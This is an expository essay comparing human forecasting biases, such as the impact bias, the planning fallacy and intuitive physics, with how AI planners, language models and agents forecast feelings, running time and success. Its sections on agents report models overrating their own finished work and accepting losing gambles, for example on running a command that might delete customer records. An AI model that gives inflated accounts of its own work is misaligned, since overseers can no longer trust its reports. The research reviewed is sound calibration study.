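No published experiment appears to test directly whether AI planners stop evaluating a route more often after a large loss than after a small one. The closest evidence concerns the opposite error, choosing a route because its first step looks good. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested language-model agents that answered questions by moving step by step through a network of linked facts. The language model stayed the same, and only the planning method changed. Agents that chose the best-looking next step did much worse as the questions required more steps. They also fell into what the paper calls myopic traps, where an attractive first step leads to a poor region of the network.

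An agent of this kind would also avoid the large loss in the six-state task. In state 3, it would choose an immediate loss of 20 over an immediate loss of 70. The choice would look like aversive pruning, but the agent would be ignoring the future after every move, good or bad. In state 6, it would therefore take the immediate gain of 20, whereas people with enough moves left nearly always accepted a small loss to reach the gain of 140.

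Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by averaging the results of many simulated continuations, comes somewhat closer to the human pattern. Sezener and colleagues explain that its most popular version tends to avoid simulations likely to give low rewards, even when they would help it choose a better action. Exploring first moves more widely improves its performance. But the method responds to a branch's average result, not to a single large loss, and it gives rarely explored branches a bonus that can lead it to explore them again.

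Testing a search program for aversive pruning should be easier than testing a person, because researchers can record every step the program examines. They could give it the six-state task, vary only the size of the large loss, and count how often the program searches beyond it. A language model is harder to test this way because it may not write down every option it evaluates.

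## People predicting how future events will feel

Huys's volunteers knew exactly how many pence each move would cost them, but most harms have no such figure. Someone thinking of leaving a secure job has to judge how bad failure would feel, and for how long. People often overestimate this, an error psychologists call the impact bias. It belongs to the scoring step of the five-step simulation check, because a person can correctly predict losing a job and still misjudge how much the loss will hurt.

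According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of the research, people predict well whether an event will feel good or bad. Their errors are mostly about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

In 2007, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people predict how an event will feel by imagining it and noticing how they feel as they do. For example, someone due to have a colonoscopy pictures it, becomes anxious, and takes that anxiety as a guide to how they will feel on the day. This method is reliable only if imagining the event affects the person as the real event will, and if everything else affecting their mood has the same influence at both times.

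### Four defects of imagined events

Gilbert and Wilson described four ways in which imagined events break these conditions. They are unrepresentative, reduced to essentials, abbreviated and detached from context.

People's simulations of future events are unrepresentative because people build them from memories, and the memories that come to mind are often extreme. In *The least likely of times* (2005), Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts. PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes one of the three studies, in which 62 subway passengers recalled missing a train and predicted how they would feel if they missed another. Passengers made less extreme forecasts when they were asked to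 recall several occasions or the worst one. Asking for the worst one apparently helped because, as The Psychologist explains, those passengers knew that their example was unusual. The error therefore comes more from treating an extreme memory as typical than from recalling it.

An unrepresentative memory can also make a harm seem milder than it was. In another experiment, people held an arm in ice water for 90 seconds, and the experimenters warmed the water slightly for the last 30. People tended to remember the ending, so they underestimated how painful it would be to do it again.

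People also leave out minor details when they imagine events. Someone imagining a night at the theatre pictures the stage but not the search for a parking space. In one experiment, researchers described an interesting lecture at an inconvenient place and a boring one at a convenient place. Participants who were told the lectures were a year away expected to go to the interesting one, while those told they were the next day expected to go to the convenient one. This experiment measured intentions, so it is only indirect evidence about feelings. If most of the omitted details are mild, people will expect good events to be better than they are and bad events to be worse.

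The third defect is that people imagine the beginning of an event more than what follows, so they overlook how people adapt. For example, Happier Lives Institute says that people who try to imagine being blind tend to imagine becoming blind. In one experiment, a researcher gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Some cards carried two extra questions, "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem explained. Twenty minutes later, students with these cards were less happy than the others, because people get used to an event faster once they feel they understand it. Students who only imagined receiving the cards expected the extra questions to make them happier.

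Finally, people's present circumstances influence how they expect to feel in the future. Hungry people wrongly expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day, and people who have just eaten wrongly expect to dislike it for dinner. This influence can make people overestimate or underestimate their future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note that people who are calm when they make a forecast can underestimate how strongly they will feel.

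### Neglect of coping

People who suffer a setback soon start explaining it away. Those turned down for a job, for example, decide that the job was dull or the interviewer biased, usually without noticing they are doing it. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) argued that people overlook this process when they predict how they will feel, and tested the idea in six studies.

In the first, students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted an average of 3.89 for two months after one. Students who had been through one in the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the first group's current happiness of 5.27. The two groups were different people, however, and some in the second may have wanted the breakup. Similarly, assistant professors predicted an average of 3.42 for the first five years after failing to get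 tenure, a permanent post. Those who had failed to get it within the past five years reported 4.71, but there were only seven of them.

In the third study, researchers questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and telephoned the same voters a month later. They reached 15 supporters of the losing candidate. Before the result, these supporters had rated their happiness at 5.00 and predicted it would be 4.07 if she lost. A month later, they rated it 5.33. Their opinion of the winner had also risen from 2.93 to 3.60, although he had not yet taken office and they had expected no change.

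Across these three studies, the average effect size was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good events, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Neglect of coping would produce this difference, since people have no reason to explain away good fortune. But Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the bad events may simply have been more powerful than the good ones.

A laboratory experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Female students applied for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide alone, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three would decide, based on relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Everyone was then turned down. The first group should have found the rejection easier to explain away, because the decision was unfair. The table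 shows average changes in happiness, on a ten-point scale, for the 39 students who made forecasts first.

| Decision | Predicted, at once | Reported, at once | Predicted, after ten minutes | Reported, after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| Unfair | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

The students expected the fairness of a rejection to make almost no difference to how they would feel. Ten minutes after the rejection, however, students who had been rejected unfairly were as happy as when they arrived, while those rejected fairly were not. The difference between the two groups at that point was statistically significant, but the test of the whole pattern was not.

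In another of the studies, women read a newspaper story about a baby's accidental death, in which the parents and babysitter were either careless or blameless. Readers became less upset when they could blame someone, whereas women who read only a summary expected to be equally upset by both versions. This result is harder to interpret because in the version with careless adults, the baby also had severe brain damage and only a few years to live.

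### Focalism

Neglect of coping can't easily explain why people also overestimate how long good events will please them. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed a second cause. When people predict how they will feel after an event, they focus on that event and neglect everything else that will be going on. This focalism is a form of the fourth defect, detachment from context.

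In one study, American college football fans at two universities listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game. Only 3 of 283 responses mentioned the game, and the fans were no happier after wins than after losses.

If focalism causes the error, making people think about the rest of their lives should reduce it. The researchers asked 27 fans at the University of Virginia to predict their happiness after a game about two months away. Some first filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends. Fans without the diary predicted that on the day after a win they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale. Their team won, and they reported being 0.14 points below their usual happiness. Fans who had filled in the diary predicted a rise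 of 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54.

The diary cut the average overestimate from 1.57 points to 0.62. With so few fans, the evidence that it made people more accurate was only marginal (*P* = 0.10). The evidence that it changed their forecasts was stronger, and a larger study of 88 fans found a similar change. Fans who filled in the diary also expected to think about the game less, which seemed to explain why they expected it to affect them less.

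### The dispute over how to ask

In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and to predict how happy they will be in general. After the election, the researchers ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people misread the first question as asking how they will feel when they think about the loss, because they have just imagined it.

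How people feel when they think about an event can differ greatly from how they feel on average. Suppose someone feels four points less happy whenever they think about a lost election, but thinks about it for only 5% of the day. If the loss doesn't affect them otherwise, their average happiness falls by 0.2 points. A forecast of a four-point drop would be right for the moments when they think about the loss, but twenty times too high for the day as a whole. Levine and colleagues cite a real example. People who recorded their emotions over several days gave similar reports a few months before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet they still felt intense sadness, anger and anxiety when asked about the attacks.

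Levine and colleagues surveyed students before and after the 2008 US presidential election and analysed the 394 who had a clear preference. Before the election, some students predicted how happy they would be in general and others how happy they would be about the result. The later survey asked some about their general happiness and others about their happiness with the result. Students predicted their feelings about the result accurately. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it with no mention of the election. Further studies found that most people misread the general question, and that clearer wording reduced the overestimate.

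Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 1998. They argued that when people fail to consider how seldom they will think about an event, they are making a real forecasting error, not showing an artefact of the questions. Levine and colleagues agree that this error, known as focalism, is real, but point out that misunderstanding the question would be a different matter.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert said that the critics' meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remained when they dropped or recoded the disputed results.

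Later work by Lench and Levine supports a narrower version of the impact bias. According to a summary of their research grant on Grantome, a grant database, people in preliminary findings overestimated how often and how long they would feel an emotion. They predicted its intensity much more accurately, though they tended to underestimate it slightly.

The wording of the question may have inflated the error in many of the earlier studies. But it doesn't explain why the job applicants failed to foresee the effect of fairness, since both groups answered the same questions only minutes after the rejection. It also doesn't remove the practical problem for a harm check, which has to score how much an outcome will affect a person's life, including when they are thinking about something else.

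### Asking someone who has had the experience

One remedy is to rely on another person's reaction to an event instead of imagining the event. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph. Others learned only how much another student had enjoyed a date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. Students also predicted their reaction to a peer's evaluation of them more accurately when they knew how another student had reacted than when they knew about the evaluation itself. Yet people believed information about the event would be more useful.

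Another person's report avoids all four defects because that person lived through the whole event, including its details and context. The report helps only to the extent that people react alike, and it has to cover the period being predicted. Someone a week after an amputation can't say what the fifth year is like. Such reports may be unavailable for rare harms and are always unavailable for fatal ones.

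### The same defects in a learned predictor

Each defect suggests a fault that a machine might have and an intervention that should reduce the resulting error if the machine has it.

| Defect in people | Matching fault in a learned predictor | Intervention that should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | Extreme cases are too common in its training data | Add ordinary cases |
| Reduced to essentials | Its summary of the situation drops minor details | Restore the details |
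| Abbreviated | Its horizon ends before people adapt | Lengthen the horizon |
| Detached from context | It ignores other events, or assumes that present conditions will last | Include other events and changing conditions |

A machine could share one of these faults with people and still err in the opposite direction. Predicting only a short time ahead exaggerates the harm of a disappointment, which fades, but misses most of the harm of smoking, which comes decades later. Unrepresentative examples can also cause errors in either direction. People who remember their worst missed train overestimate the harm of missing another, whereas a machine trained mainly on uneventful days would underestimate harm.

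Neglect of coping needs a separate test, because a predictor could simulate the five years after a failed tenure bid in detail and still miss the recovery if it had no information about how people reinterpret their failures. Simulating more years wouldn't help. The predictor would need reports from people at different times after the event. With those reports, it should predict a faster recovery from an unfair rejection than from a fair one.

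### Language models and people's feelings

Language models learn from text that includes people's predictions of their feelings and their accounts of how they later felt. If a student asks a model how happy they would be two months after a breakup, the model could give the typical forecast, about 3.9 on Gilbert's scale, or the typical later report, about 5.4. A model that copied people's forecasts perfectly would also copy their impact bias.

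Much of the early work measured how well models' judgements agreed with people's. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's judgements about emotion broadly matched human data. One test was whether the model associated fear with an undesirable event that might happen. A model can pass such a test without being able to predict how long the fear will last. *Hi-EF* (2024) comes closer to forecasting, since its task is to predict one person's next emotion in a two-person interaction from the recent context and the other person's current emotion. But the impact bias mostly concerns how people feel later, once they have had time to cope or turn to other things.

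In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted each set of ratings with a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power, *ρ*. Doubling the amount doubles the rating if *ρ* is 1, but raises it by only about 15% if *ρ* is 0.2.

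When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, *ρ* was below 0.4 for all nine models trained to follow instructions. Some gave near-maximum ratings to tiny sums. Eight of the nine also rated gains more strongly overall than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains about +50 and large losses about −26. A harm check that averaged these ratings would favour an even bet to win or lose £10. The tenth model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, also rated gains more strongly, so instruction training is unlikely to be the only cause.

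The apparently extreme impact bias in a near-maximum rating for winning 20 pence seems to come largely from rating the amount on its own. When Marks and Vollberg gave two of the models all the outcomes in one prompt, *ρ* rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the preference for gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. As in the dispute over human forecasts, the way of asking changed the size of the apparent error.

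The models' bias towards gains is also the opposite of the human error. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argue in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that people expect losses to feel worse than they do, because they fail to foresee how they will rationalise them. The models' separate ratings gave losses less weight relative to gains than human ratings did. Their choices between a gamble and a sure amount showed neither bias strongly. Most models largely followed expected value, and their ratings of feelings did not reliably predict their choices better than the sums of money did. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's rating of how bad an outcome would feel will guide what it does.

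Marks and Vollberg asked for these ratings in the first person to measure each model's own valuations instead of its predictions about a user, so their results can't show whether a model would forecast a particular person's feelings accurately. None of these three studies compares a model's forecast with both the person's own forecast and their later report, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Early research on people had a similar gap. Those studies recorded forecasts but not later feelings, so they could not test accuracy (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003).

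To fill the gap, researchers would need to follow people through real events, such as exam results or job applications. They would record each person's forecast beforehand, give a model the same information, and later ask the person how they felt, using questions that separate feelings about the event from general happiness. If the model's answers were closer to the forecasts than to the later reports, a prompt listing the person's other plans for the week could test for focalism, as the diary did with the football fans. The events would have to be new, because a model may have been trained on the published studies and could repeat their findings about breakups and tenure.

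## People and language models predicting their own time and success

Before starting a project, people have to predict how long it will take and whether it will succeed. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Such underestimates can do harm when other plans depend on them, for example when a hospital closes a ward for repairs that take longer than planned.

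Recent language-model agents mostly overestimate how long their own work will take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy. Most models that researchers have tested also overestimate their chances of success, which looks more like a human error.

### The inside and outside views

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named the planning fallacy and distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view thinks through the steps of the particular project, while one taking the outside view sets those details aside and asks how long similar projects took.

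The inside view produces underestimates because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each unlikely. Suppose a building project faces ten independent sources of delay, such as a strike or a late delivery, each with a 5% chance. The planner can reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners often add some spare time, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that they stay too close to their first estimate. The outside view uses the record of past projects, which includes their delays, so nobody has to foresee the particular delay.

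In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested these ideas in five studies. In the first, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis predicted when they would submit it. Each gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

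| Forecast | Average prediction (days) | Average actual time (days) | Students who finished in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so they understate the error. Students who predicted a later date generally finished later (*r* = 0.77), so the forecasts were still informative.

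The students' average best guess was 6.5 days from the best case and 14.7 days from the worst. They could imagine things going badly, but they gave this little weight in their best guesses. Newby-Clark and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2000, finding that people largely disregarded pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long a task would take.

In a later study, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while making a forecast. People mostly described how they would do the task and said little about earlier tasks. When they explained why they had missed past predictions, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to recur. In another study, the bias disappeared among people told to connect their past experience with their forecast. This is good evidence for Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that the error comes from neglecting the past.

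### Misremembered durations

People might instead consult the past but misremember it. Someone who remembers a two-hour job as taking 90 minutes will predict 90 minutes for the next one, even without being optimistic. Roy (2014) defends this account in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, a review that draws mainly on his own research. He points out that the same factors distort people's memories of how long a task took and their predictions, and that correcting those memories is one of the few interventions known to make predictions more accurate.

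In *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, Thomas and König (2018) compared the accounts by varying what people had done before. In their first experiment, 40 students attended two sessions a week apart. Half formatted a seven-page essay in both sessions, while the others built a 68-piece toy castle in the first and formatted the essay in the second.

In the first session, students formatting the essay predicted that it would take 15.6 minutes on average, but it took 33.8. Those building the castle predicted 20.5 minutes and took 18.8, a slight overestimate that could be due to chance. A week later, students who had already formatted the essay predicted 33.4 minutes for the essay task and took 30.1. Those who had built the castle predicted 19.7 minutes for the same task and took 38.1.

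Neither account fits these results well. The students seem to have used their experience without being told to, contrary to the idea that people ignore the past. Thomas had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier thesis, where people predicted a task's duration more accurately if they had done all or much of it before. A further experiment is also hard to reconcile with the memory account. Thomas and König told only some students how long their first task had taken, and this made no difference to the bias. Experience of the same task helped whether or not students knew its exact duration.

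Another possibility is anchoring, in which people start from the duration of an earlier task and adjust it too little. They then underestimate the new task's duration if the earlier task was shorter and overestimate it if the earlier task was longer. Thomas and König cite experiments that found errors in both directions. If anchoring is part of the cause, a machine could anchor as people do and still overestimate how long its tasks will take.

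### Language models predicting their running time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four language models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then timed them. The median forecast was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of a four- to sevenfold overestimate applies only to these two. The other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with how long the tasks took.

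These models are now old, and most of the tasks took them under 90 seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three much newer agents on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. Each agent forecast its running time in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median running time | Average ratio of forecast to running time |
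|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

The last column makes the forecasts look better than they were, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable.

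An agent's forecasts can also look accurate by luck. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the thesis students had to fit their writing around the rest of their lives, whereas an agent works without interruption. But interruptions can't fully explain why people underestimate how long a task will take, since Thomas and König's students underestimated the essay task in a laboratory where they had nothing else to do.

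### Why models overestimate their running time

A language model has no internal clock and usually has no information about how fast it is running. In Garikaparthi's example, the same code takes 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. This explains why models' time forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they are usually too long.

The overestimates could come from the training text, which contains many statements about how long tasks take people. A model that gives a human duration for its own work will predict too long a time, because it writes much faster than a person. This explanation fits GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took a few seconds.

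When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked newer models how long a skilled human professional would need, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer than those for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer, so these models don't simply repeat human durations. For one large programming project, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. But on short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person. Both models' forecasts were also more exaggerated for short tasks than for long ones, so human durations may still explain much of the error on short tasks.

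If so, these models are in effect taking an outside view with the wrong reference class, or set of past cases. This is more like misremembering or anchoring than taking the inside view. A person may start from a remembered duration that is too short, while a model may start from the time a human would take, which is too long for the model.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models might learn durations from timestamps in their training data, or rely on assumptions about how fast they generate text. Their experiments can't separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers could run the same model at two speeds and tell it which one applies. A model that divides the estimated length of its work by its speed should halve its forecast when the speed doubles, whereas one that relies on human durations should not.

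Giving a model more information about the task doesn't reliably improve its forecasts. In a preliminary study, Sol and Claude Opus 5 made forecasts from the task description alone, then with documentation, and then with a chance to explore the program they had to reproduce. Their forecasts didn't become consistently more accurate, and Sol's became longer.

### Predicting success

Forecasters can be too optimistic about their success on average. Separately, they can fail to tell the tasks they will complete from those they won't. The ability to tell these tasks apart is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

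In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems, warning them that failure would be very costly. Every model was overconfident on average, although most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

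Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 longer tasks that involved fixing faults in existing software. After each step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. As they learned more about the task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to complete. Models trained to reason at length before answering estimated their chances no better than the others.

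This growing confidence could be a form of the inside view, since each completed step makes the plan look closer to success. But a model could also become overconfident without any planning, as happens when a world model learns mostly from successful actions. Barkan and colleagues had no human results on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether programmers' confidence would also rise.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent results are mixed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rate their own finished programs from 0 to 100 before seeing any test results. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and Sol also overrated itself. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Even so, on one project Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol scored 14.5%, though each had guessed about 70%.

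### A losing gamble that looks profitable

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. A model could decline each contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved a programming problem and losing $1 if it failed. If *p* is the probability of success, accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a model maximises its expected profit by accepting only when *p* is above 50%.

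Suppose the true probability is 40% but the model estimates 70%. Based on that estimate, the contract would gain 40 cents on average, so the model accepts it. The contract actually loses 20 cents on average. The choice is sensible given the estimate, so better reasoning about gambles wouldn't help.

Smaller errors matter when a failure loses more than a success gains. If failure costs $9 and success still pays $1, the model needs a 90% chance of success to break even. If it estimates 95% when the true probability is 85%, it calculates an average gain of 50 cents but actually loses 50 cents on average. The payoffs are closer to these when a software agent decides whether to run a command that might delete a customer's records.

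The models in the experiment behaved much like the one in this example. Their decisions were somewhat risk-averse and roughly rational given their own estimates, but they overestimated their chances of success. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. They instructed each model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and after each accepted contract the model learned whether it had succeeded.

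All the models still predicted success more than half the time at the ninth contract. But several accepted fewer contracts as they went on, and their profits rose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth contract, close to the ideal rate, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

The extra profit came mainly from caution, since discrimination improved only slightly. Caution raises profit only if a model already has some discrimination. Suppose half the contracts have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance, and a model estimates these chances at 95% and 65%. It accepts all the contracts and breaks even. If it accepted only those it rated above 80%, it would earn an average of 60 cents on each. A model that gave every contract the same estimate could only accept them all or decline them all, and would make no profit either way.

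Buehler and colleagues eliminated people's bias by having them connect past experience with their forecast. A similar instruction, given along with the record of failures, reduced the bias in some language models but did not eliminate it in any. The human experiment tested predictions of time and the model experiment tested predictions of success, so this difference is only weak evidence that the biases have different causes.

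### Whether models favour good outcomes in general

A model might also expect things to go well when the task isn't its own. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure this in 16 models. For each of 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, they asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They then calculated a score called Skew, with both probabilities in per cent:

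Skew = *P*(success) − (100 − *P*(failure))

Fourteen models scored as optimistic, between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored as pessimistic.

The score equals *P*(success) + *P*(failure) − 100. It does not measure optimism, because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. A model that gives success 80% and failure 35% scores +15, and so does a model that gives success 35% and failure 80%. If success and failure are equally likely, a model that gives success 80% and failure 20% is too optimistic, but it scores zero.

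A positive score shows only that a model's two answers add up to more than 100%. Such a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's average estimates for success and for failure were both above 50%. The scenarios are invented and have no true probabilities, so they can't show whether a model's forecasts are too optimistic. Testing that would require comparing how often the model predicted good and bad outcomes for real events with how often those outcomes happened.

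Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after post-training, including alignment training, which is meant to turn a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant that behaves as its developers intend. The score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models (from +16.1 to +2.1 in Qwen3-8B, whose answers became nearly consistent) and rose in all four pairs of Llama models (from +1.9 to +21.9 in Llama-3.1-8B). Post-training can therefore strongly affect how a model answers questions about probability, and the effect differs between model families. It remains unclear whether post-training makes models more optimistic.

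### Remedies

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the outside view with a forecaster's knowledge of the case. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate, and judges how well such estimates usually predict the result. The final forecast lies between the class average and the intuitive estimate:

forecast = class average + *c* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

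The value of *c* ranges from 0, if intuitive estimates are worthless, to 1, if they are perfect. If similar projects took 50 days on average and the intuitive estimate is 30 days, a *c* of 0.5 gives a forecast of 40 days. Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version that compares predicted with actual costs across a large sample of projects. The same approach works for time. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as their best guesses on average, so a similar student who guesses 34 days could plan for about 56. This corrects the average error while still using what the student knows about their own thesis.

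Buehler's experiment, in which the bias disappeared, supports using past experience to predict completion times. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, however long it sounds. But in Buehler's fifth study, observers who predicted other people's completion times relied more on past experience and overestimated those times.

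Developers can easily build a reference class for an agent by logging its runs. The records should come from the same model on similar hardware, since the agent's errors may come from relying on human durations. The agent may be able to use these records, because in *OptimismBench* every model gave the correct probability when the scenario stated how often the outcome occurs. Repeating a stated figure is much easier than choosing the right comparison, though. New kinds of action also have no such records, and they are often the actions for which a harm check matters most.

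Breaking a task into parts can remind people of work they had forgotten. Kruger and Evans reported in 2004 that people who listed a task's components made longer and less biased predictions. The list may still omit unforeseen delays, and Kahneman and Tversky warned that adding up components encourages the inside view. A longer forecast would usually be less accurate for an agent that already overestimates its running time.

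The same method might help more with forecasts of success. If a task has 20 independent steps, all essential, and an agent gives each a 98% chance of working, it should give the whole task only a 67% chance. The method helps only if the estimates for the individual steps are accurate.

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. This may reveal problems the team can fix, but there is less reason to expect it to improve forecasts. When the thesis students imagined everything going badly, their average underestimate fell from 21.6 days to 6.9. Their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because they were too early or too late by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for their best guesses. The worst-case forecasts were longer, which made them too long for some students, while others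 still took longer than they had forecast.

A general warning seems to have a similar effect on a language model. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average probability estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, but this drop doesn't show that it got better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Asking a model to review specific work may help more. In Barkan's software tasks, several Claude Sonnet models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after reviewing the answer they had just submitted. These estimates came too late to help the models decide whether to attempt the task.

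## People and video models predicting physical events

Someone deciding whether to walk past a stack of crates has to predict whether the crates will fall. Video models now make similar predictions by generating a video of what happens next from an image. A simulation check could use such a video to look for harm before a robot acts.

People usually predict everyday physical events well, but they become unreliable close to a tipping point and sometimes leave out an object that matters. Current video models fail in a more basic way, often generating the same future for two scenes that differ in the one detail that decides the outcome.

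### Noisy simulation

In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person mentally runs the scene forward several times and notes how often the tower falls. Each run starts from a slightly different arrangement because the person can't see exactly where the blocks are. *Life and Understanding*, a paper on how nervous systems come to understand, explains that the theory treats these runs as statistical samples and assumes only elementary physics and rough calculation.

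Suppose one block rests on another, with its centre 1 cm inside the lower block's edge. The upper block is stable, because it would tip only if its centre were past the edge. But suppose the person's estimate of its position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The block then starts past the edge in about 16% of simulated runs, so the person puts the chance of a fall at about 16%.

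The person may also allow for forces they can't see, such as someone bumping the table. If bumps shift the block by a random distance, again with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 cm, and the judged chance of a fall rises to about 24%. With the block's centre 1 cm past the edge, it would be 76%, and with the centre 3 cm inside, it would be under 2%. Noise therefore pulls people's judgments toward 50% in close cases, making them too pessimistic about towers that barely stand and too optimistic about those that barely fall, but it has little effect in clear cases.

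Running only a few mental simulations also causes errors. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) note in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* that people may consider only a handful of simulations at a time. If a tower has a 24% chance of falling in each simulation, someone who runs five will see it stay standing in all of them about a quarter of the time, and will see no danger.

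### Errors that noise doesn't explain

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues found that people often expect an object on a curved path to keep curving when nothing is making it curve. A ball leaving a curved tube actually rolls on in a straight line. People also tend to think that an object dropped from a plane falls straight down, although it keeps the plane's forward speed. Ignoring air resistance, a parcel dropped from 500 metres by a plane flying at 50 metres per second takes about ten seconds to fall and lands about 500 metres ahead of the point directly below its release. People's guesses are wrong in a consistent direction, rather than scattered around the right answer as they would be if random noise caused the errors.

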